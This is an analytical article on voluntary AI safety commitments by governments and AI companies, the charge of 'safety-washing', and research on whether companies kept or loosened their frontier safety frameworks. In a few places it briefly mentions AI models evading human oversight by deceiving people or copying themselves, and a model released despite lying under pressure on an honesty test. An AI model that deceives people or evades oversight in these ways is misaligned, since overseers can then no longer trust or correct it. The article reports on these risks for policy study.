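# Signing AI safety promises while opposing binding AI rules: the charge of safety-washing

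## What governments and companies have promised about AI safety

Since 2023, governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about safety. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft, and not to build or release a model whose risks they cannot contain. Governments have promised mainly to study the risks and to cooperate. No court or regulator can enforce these promises. Some signers have also resisted laws on the same subjects. Critics call this safety-washing, because the signers gain credit for a promise while working to avoid a legal duty to keep it. Defenders reply that a signer may sincerely think flexible rules work better for a technology that changes so fast.

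Much of this dispute depends on what the signers promised, which was often less than headlines at the time suggested.

### The White House commitments, 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

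The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies would:

- have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find faults ("red-teaming"), looking among other things for help with biological weapons, hacking ability and a capacity for self-copying;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
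- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

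These commitments vary in how easily anyone could catch a company breaking them. Outsiders can see that a report is missing, but not that a company has failed to "prioritize" research. Commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else on the market in mid-2023, so they did not apply to a model that only matched GPT-4. The larger gap is that the companies agreed to test their models but did not agree to do anything in particular if a model failed. The text sets no level of danger at which work must stop, and it provides for no inspector or penalty.

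The sentence about how long the commitments last matters more for the safety-washing charge than any of the eight items. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The White House went further in its preamble, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies therefore signed a document in which law was expected to replace their promises. However, they did not promise to support such a law, and the preamble states the administration's position.

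### The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed on a declaration. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. Companies attended the summit but were not parties to the declaration.

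In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating governments accept that the most capable general-purpose models, which they call frontier AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of human control. They single out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each country develops its own "risk-based policies", recognising that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". On regulation, they say only that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. They say developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities.

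The Bletchley Declaration does not prohibit any type of AI system, capability or use, and none of the governments that signed it promised to pass a law. A government that later blocks an AI statute at home has therefore not broken the declaration. Critics can fairly accuse it of inconsistency only on the basis of the alarm it expressed at Bletchley.

### The Seoul texts, May 2024

Six months later the UK and South Korea co-hosted a second summit, which produced two main statements by governments and one by companies. The Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one of these, the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They call for cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and support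 a network of public AI safety institutes. They say only that they "note" the companies' promises.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer, more specific statement. They named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not define the level at which either ability would pose a severe risk, but planned to identify such thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, is not on either list of Seoul signatories.

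Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signers. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. By then, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed similarly worded domestic commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

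*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item in an opening passage. It adds a promise that each company will publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. The framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does if it finds them. The companies also agreed to a point at which they would stop, which the White House text lacked. If risks pass thresholds that a company has defined in advance, it may continue only if it can bring the risks back below those thresholds. Otherwise, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

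### What the promise to stop amounts to

That clause is the nearest thing in any of these texts to a prohibition, and it is a conditional one.

Each company sets its own threshold. It must explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of situations that would cross it, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. A company may define the threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It should take input from its home government "as appropriate". The text sets no minimum, so two companies can set very different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both keep the promise.

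The company also judges whether it has reached the threshold. Under the fourth paragraph, signers continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk stays below it. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations in their risk assessments, again "as appropriate". In the eighth paragraph, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company can keep this promise by disclosing that it involves none.

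The text sets no consequence for a company that breaks its word. No body hears complaints, nobody can impose a fine, and there is no procedure for removing a signer. The signers reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company that found its new model over the limit could therefore raise the limit, explain why, and arguably still comply.

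The promise still has some value. Before Seoul most of the signers had published no such policy, and journalists, employees and legislators can hold a company to a published threshold. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge" whether individual companies are doing enough. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the agreement to set out "red lines". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also approved, but added that the promise "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". All three comments come from the UK government's own press release, which makes Bengio's reservation more significant. For *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and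 the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Binding and nonbinding as a matter of degree

Lawyers call norms with legal force hard law and norms without it soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) point out in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that how sharp this distinction is depends on a person's role. A judge has to decide whether an instrument is binding, while negotiators have many options and can weaken an agreement in several ways without giving up its legal form.

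Shaffer and Pollack adopt a scheme associated with the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal and set out in full in *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). It classifies rules by obligation, precision and delegation, which can vary independently. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much power it gives a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply it. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but so general that it required little. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise duties but gave third parties hardly any power to apply them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights, was fairly precise but expressly non-binding.

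Abbott and colleagues built the scheme for agreements among states, with a domestic statute as their model of hard law, but it also works for company promises. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good statute to compare with the Seoul text because it covers much of the same ground. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect in January 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the penalty figure comes from an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature.

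| | Seoul commitments (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low. The companies describe their undertakings as "voluntary commitments". | High. A large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. |
| Precision | Mixed. There is a deadline for publishing a framework, but companies choose their own thresholds and the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. | Higher, with a gap. The law defines catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and gives 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Companies still choose their own thresholds. |
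| Delegation | Almost none. Each company assesses itself. | High. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. |

The two differ far more in obligation and delegation than in what they ask a company to do. The statute requires less on one point, since it has no counterpart to the Seoul clause on stopping. Under the statute, a large developer must hold back a model only if its own framework says it will not release models above some threshold. It can still amend the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

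Abbott and colleagues distinguish a rule's content from its legal force, because a nonbinding declaration and a statute can have the same content. The safety-washing charge depends on this distinction. If a company opposes a law that requires what it has already promised, it can hardly be objecting to the content itself. It may object, with more or less justification, to the penalties, the law's definitions, or a state legislating where the company would prefer Congress to act.

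### Lobbying and the records it leaves

Companies that oppose a law mostly do so by lobbying, which means trying to influence legislators' and officials' decisions, directly or through hired firms and trade associations. The US federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that spend above a threshold to report each quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to report which side they took, so researchers look for that in public letters, testimony and, in California, the committee analyses that list a bill's registered supporters and opponents. Federal election filings show donations to candidates and to super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates.

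In the European Union, lobbyists report their yearly spending and the laws they track in a Transparency Register. The European Commission publishes its commissioners' and senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, along with the written comments companies submit to public consultations. Much of the rest, such as a phone call to a legislator's aide or a draft amendment a company shares privately, becomes public only if somebody leaks it or a journalist obtains it through a freedom-of-information request.

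## What safety-washing means and how the accusation is argued

Safety-washing means gaining credit for a safety promise while working to avoid being bound to keep it. The accusation applies only to someone who has made a promise and gained by it, for instance in goodwill among customers or legislators. The signer must also be resisting a legal duty to do what it promised. A company that signed the Seoul commitments and later lobbied against an AI bill has therefore not necessarily engaged in safety-washing. The bill may have dealt with copyright or electricity prices, on which the company had promised nothing, or the company may have wanted a stricter bill.

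A company can be safety-washing even if it keeps its promise, but only if it opposes binding rules in order to avoid the duties they would impose. A company that opposes a law because it believes the law would make AI less safe also ends up free of the duty, but that isn't its aim. The two companies can look the same from outside, so arguments about particular signers often become arguments about sincerity.

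Some AI researchers also use "safety-washing" to mean presenting a general gain in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A more capable model may score better on what its developer calls a safety test simply because it is better at tests. This complaint is about research claims, not promises or laws.

### The older charge of ethics washing

Critics made a similar complaint about AI ethics several years before the Bletchley summit, when companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, put the total at more than 70 sets of recommendations in two years.

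In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that both companies and governments treated ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. One of his examples was an ethics team member at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, who stressed at a conference how ethically the company behaved but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning voluntary ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law. He pointed out that people would have no legal remedy if a company violated their rights under such guidelines.

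Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. Its makers should involve everyone with a stake in it early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, explain their decisions, and keep to stable standards that they can justify. They should not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights, and should say how their commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict. The Seoul commitments would fail the oversight criterion. The White House commitments do slightly better on the relation to law, because they mention the regulation that would replace them.

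Writers on ethics washing disagree about what the accused must have intended. Thomas Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, defined it as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Ben Green (2021) described it as promoting talk of ethics to defuse criticism and regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. ACT Wiki's *Ethics washing*, a short reference entry for corporate treasurers, requires only that ethical concern be overstated, "potentially with the effect - or intention" of delaying law. Others use the term even more loosely. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* applies it to companies that co-opt ethicists, and a University of Oxford commentary uses it for calming an ethical worry with "a meaningless kitemark".

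Floridi avoided some of this confusion by using two terms. "Ethics bluewashing" means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. "Ethics lobbying" means exploiting ethics to delay, weaken or avoid "good and necessary legislation". Safety-washing combines the undeserved reputation sought through bluewashing with the political aim of ethics lobbying, but its definition omits the words "good and necessary". If it included them, a company could escape the charge by arguing that the bill was bad, and every dispute about hypocrisy would become a dispute about the bill's merits.

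In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) called the opposite mistake ethics bashing. She argued that critics had become so used to seeing ethics as a cover that they dismissed moral philosophy itself, along with its use in judging competing policies. A critic who treats every nonbinding safety promise as a sham makes the same error.

### What safety-washing is not

Greenwashing, the model for all these terms, means giving a false impression that a company's conduct is more environmentally friendly than it is. A safety-washing company, however, may describe its conduct accurately. It may test its models as promised and say so. If it misleads people, it does so about whether it would accept a duty to keep testing them.

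Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's policy and its practice decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. To protect that legitimacy, they let the structures drift apart from their daily work. An AI company decouples when its engineers ignore its published safety framework. It may have no political aim, since organisations that follow the same expectations tend to become alike, as Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*. Some companies may have signed at Seoul largely because their competitors did. Companies also oppose binding rules without decoupling, when their engineers fully follow a framework while their lobbyists fight a statute that would require it.

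Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of, or undue influence over, the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Capture can produce strict binding rules if they burden newcomers more than established firms. A safety-washing company, by contrast, wants no binding rule on the matter, and it may succeed before any agency exists to capture.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk can be honest, and it can inform people when the sender's interests match theirs. The term describes only the promise, not what the signer does in politics. The Seoul promise is not entirely cheap talk, given the published thresholds. A company can also break a promise without lobbying, and may still support a law that would punish it for the breach.

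### The red lines in the EU's ethics guidelines

The closest precedent for today's arguments about AI prohibitions comes from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The Commission set up the 52-member group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. After the guidelines appeared in April 2019, Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, and several of his colleagues spoke to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, about how the group had written them.

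By his account, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, at first had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and came up with several:

- research on autonomous weapons;
- scoring citizens, as in China;
- automatically identifying people by facial recognition;
- AI systems that operate in disguise.

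Metzinger said the industry members then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued on publication day, she praised the group's diversity and search for consensus, and did not mention red lines.

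Earlier drafts confirm part of this story. The law firm Freshfields noted in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that a leaked early draft had a section of red lines, listing uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". By the time the AI HLEG opened its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* to public comment in December 2018, it had softened these to "critical concerns". The list still covered identification without consent, covert systems, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, but the members wrote that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these raised concerns. The drafts don't show who asked for the change or why, so the evidence on those points is the testimony of members who lost the argument.

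Industry was well placed to win it. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives in the group and four experts in ethics. Including trade associations, they put industry at 26 members, half the group. The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was also a member, made the same complaint about the balance in *Laying down the law on AI*. But industry was not behind every deletion. The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed.

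Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, answered the critics in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She wrote that the Commission had asked for nonbinding guidelines, so critics who objected to their legal status were blaming the wrong people. The group worked by consensus, so no interest could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but all of them signed. She added that members often did not divide by interest group on the most controversial points. However, her examples were artificial general intelligence and a principle of doing good, and she did not discuss the red lines. Consensus is also a weaker protection than she implied, because members who want to remove a prohibition need only withhold their agreement, though the group's rules did allow a vote if consensus failed.

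Metzinger's complaint that nothing non-negotiable remained was somewhat too strong. The group wrote in the final guidelines that some fundamental rights are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an AI system "should not proceed in that form". But like the Seoul clause on stopping, this leaves the decision to the developer. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

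His more serious accusation was that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quoted this claim and agreed with it. Ramak Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, similarly said the guidelines put off effective law enforcement. There was some delay. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. However, it published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, only about a month after the date Freshfields had given.

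Those recommendations make it hard to see the whole exercise as a stalling tactic. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* records that the group, including its industry members, proposed a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. The group also asked the EU to consider compulsory audits and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Metzinger and Hidvegi publicly condemned this report too, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). Hidvegi's organisation, Access Now, objected in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the main aim was to spread AI as fast as possible, but it welcomed the proposed ban. The Commission did not have to follow the advice. Many members were disappointed in 2020 when it published a policy paper that largely ignored their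 proposals, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

The industry members were changing the guidelines before any company had agreed to follow them, rather than opposing a law that would enforce an existing promise. A company that succeeds in this is less open to a later charge of hypocrisy, because it never has to promise what it does not want to do. The effort they put into a nonbinding text suggests that they expected it to matter, perhaps as a draft for legislation. Access Now hoped the guidelines would serve that purpose, and argued that basing them on fundamental rights would make them easier to turn into law.

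### The charge in five premises

In full, the charge against someone who signs an AI safety promise runs as follows:

1. The promise changed little.
2. The signer worked against binding rules of the same content.
3. It used the promise as a reason against them.
4. Its motive was to avoid being bound, not a belief in flexible rules.
5. Less binding law resulted.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the signer's conduct, premise 4 its motive and premise 5 the effect on the law. Safety-washing as defined above requires only that the signer opposed binding rules, had that motive and received some credit for its promise. The other premises make the accusation more serious. If the promise changed little, the signer did not deserve the credit. If the signer cited the promise to defeat a bill, the promise was part of how it opposed binding rules. If fewer or weaker laws resulted, the public may have lost protection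 as well as being misled.

A promise can change little because the company breaks it, or because the company promised only what it was already doing, in which case it can comply fully without changing anything. To establish premise 1, a critic therefore has to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the promise, which is harder than checking whether it complied.

Opposition to "the same content" is also hard to establish, since legislators rarely copy a promise word for word. A bill might require the tests that a company promised and also make the company liable for any damage its models cause. If the company opposes the bill, critics need to know whether it would still oppose it without the liability section. A company that accepts every duty in a bill but rejects any penalty for breaking them is a clearer case, because it objects to being bound.

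A company may sincerely believe that flexible rules work better and also want to save money by avoiding a statute, so the two motives in premise 4 don't exclude each other. It may also have signed for reasons unrelated to law, such as keeping up with competitors. Governments have other motives. *The emperor is naked*, a study of the 2021 UNESCO negotiations on AI ethics, rejects "ethics washing" as a description of what states did there and instead proposes "moral diplomacy", a contest for moral supremacy and political power. A government might sign a safety declaration to gain standing among other governments without having thought much about whether it wanted a treaty.

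A safety promise can lead to fewer binding rules whatever the motive behind it. If a company that believes in flexible rules makes a promise in good faith and keeps it, legislators may conclude that the problem is being handled and turn to something else, though nobody intended that result. The EU's expert group expressly denied any aim of deterring regulation. That denial is evidence of what its members intended, but the guidelines could have slowed legislation anyway.

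A company may also sign only to hold off a statute, and the statute may pass anyway. The promise may help the law's supporters, who can now propose a text that the industry has already called reasonable. Evidence that promises crowd out law therefore does not prove that any signer acted in bad faith, and a company that signed in good faith may still have done harm.

### Four invented signers

Suppose four companies can each promise to test whether their models can help with biological weapons and to withhold any model that crosses a published threshold. Legislators later propose a bill that would require these same steps.

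A company might sign a safety promise, run the tests and once cancel a release at considerable cost, then lobby against a bill that would require what it already does. Its record is strong evidence that the promise changed something, but does not refute the charge of safety-washing, which depends on why the company opposes the bill. If it fears that the bill would keep requiring today's testing methods after they become outdated, it is acting on a view about good rules. If it wants to be able to drop the tests when they become too expensive, it is safety-washing, even if it never drops them.

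A company that signs a safety promise, releases a model over its own threshold and later testifies in favour of the bill has broken its promise, and people who relied on it have good reason to be angry, but it has not engaged in safety-washing. Its position may even be consistent if it gave up an expensive safeguard because a competitor had none, and now wants a law that would make both companies pay for one.

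The case of a company that signs to buy time is harder for anyone who judges by results. Suppose the company tells legislators that they can afford to wait because of its promise. They wait two years, then copy the promise into a statute and add fines. The company was safety-washing, but its attempt to prevent binding law failed. Whether the promise led to less binding law depends on when one looks, because there was none for two years and afterwards the law covered everything in the promise. The company may later cite the statute as evidence of its good intentions, even though it made the promise to delay such a law.

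The remaining company refuses to sign. Its chief executive tells a public hearing that the tests are a waste of money and asks legislators to reject the bill. The company gains no credit for a promise, so the charge of safety-washing does not apply. Yet its models go untested, and it may do more than any of the others to defeat the bill. Safety-washing is a kind of hypocrisy, and whether a company is guilty of it is a poor measure of how much danger the company creates. If critics direct their anger only at hypocrites, a company can best avoid criticism by promising nothing.

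## Whether companies kept their promises

The first premise of the safety-washing charge is that the promises made little difference. Researchers have mostly tested this by checking whether companies kept them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The fullest test covers the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the exact words of the official text. The commitment on social risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance privacy and takes steps to protect children. Each of the 16 signers scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 if the researchers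 found no such documents.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

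The 11 companies that scored zero on protecting their weights may still have protected them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to tell the public what they were doing. A company may keep its protections secret for fear of helping thieves, and some signers hardly develop models at all. The terms also changed between rounds of signing. For the eight companies that joined in September 2023, the White House limited the commitments to models more powerful than the company's own best model. A company that released nothing more powerful could score zero on an indicator without breaking its commitments.

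A high score can also mislead, since "takes steps to protect children" is an easy test to pass. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an automated search for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. That was about six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did, so a company could earn points for things it did before it promised anything. The evidence also ends only five months after Apple signed, so it covers none of the models released since then.

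### Which Seoul signers published a safety framework

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reported that the other eight of the 20 signers had failed to honour the commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks and still found only twelve companies with one in September 2026, 18 months after METR's count.

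The table combines the publication dates in Zhu's collection with the names in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online tracker.

| What the signer did | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before signing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Magic |
| Published one by the time of the French summit | Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere |
| Published late | Nvidia (by about a week), xAI (draft on time, full version in August 2025) |
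| Published something else | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nvidia's lateness hardly matters, since it had joined the commitments only that month. xAI is harder to judge. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher described xAI's February draft as mostly placeholders and said the full version came six months after the deadline. However, Zhu found 42 separate commitments in the draft, about as many as in OpenAI's first framework. xAI therefore had something to present at the summit, though it still called the document a draft.

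IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. The frameworks that METR does count can also lack substance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They calculated that a company adopting the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%, three times the median. They also found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. Compliance is therefore a poor measure of effort, because a company with a vague framework is less likely to be caught breaking it.

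The six companies that published nothing broke the one Seoul promise that had a deadline. A company that has stopped building advanced models may have some excuse, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) do not, since both are among the nine leading developers rated in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, confirmed that neither had a published framework when it stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories send their frameworks to regulators. It may therefore have a framework that the public cannot read, but that would not meet its Seoul promise to publish one.

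### Disputed breaches

Once a company has published a framework, disputes are about what it requires. In August 2025 xAI set an unusually clear limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, above the limit. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answered that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

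xAI's wording doesn't help its case. In the December 2025 version of the framework, which Zhu quotes, the sentence setting the limit covers "system deployment" and has no exception for coding models. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026 xAI removed the number and substituted a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. It published no account of what it had changed or why.

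In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It told critics that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. Even if OpenAI did mean this, its reading weakens the promise, because it says it has no robust way to measure that kind of independence.

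The complaint against Google is weaker. In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to run new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

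If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But Gallagher had asked about publishing evaluations, and the passage she quotes from Google's framework is about running them, so Google may have kept the promise in that passage. Outsiders cannot check, and neither the Seoul text nor Google's framework authorizes anyone but Google to decide.

### How companies loosened their frameworks

Companies can also change their promises. At Seoul, the signers reserved the right to do so if they published the changes and their reasons. Zhu traced each commitment through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

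That figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. With these included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all the changes. A count can't show whether an addition makes up for a loss, because that depends on what each one requires. Zhu relied heavily on Claude models to classify the changes, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. No second person independently checked the classifications, but two other Claude models that classified a sample produced similar overall results.

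Zhu found that the companies' announcements and change logs failed to identify 64% of significant changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 70% for changes that weakened the policies and 52% for those that strengthened them. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the people who write change logs may simply be more eager to describe new features. Still, these omissions matter for compliance because explaining changes was part of the Seoul promise. xAI had the worst record, explaining none of its revisions.

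Some of the loosening is smaller than it sounds. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for models it rates "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But the old rule already required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one still forbids outside release unless Meta has strong evidence that the risk is that low. An earlier edit may have mattered more. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones available.

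Other amendments make a company's safeguards depend on its competitors. Since April 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. In September 2025 Google added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose. There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because if a model that can help make a weapon is already available to anyone, withholding an equally capable one protects few people. But the clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest, and each company judges for itself whether a competitor has already released a comparably dangerous model.

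Anthropic has moved furthest from its original promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet its safety requirements. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the policy's change log. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place.

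Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment as well, and another to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It announced this retreat openly, saying it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable" for one company acting alone. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that Anthropic could not make commitments like the old ones alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

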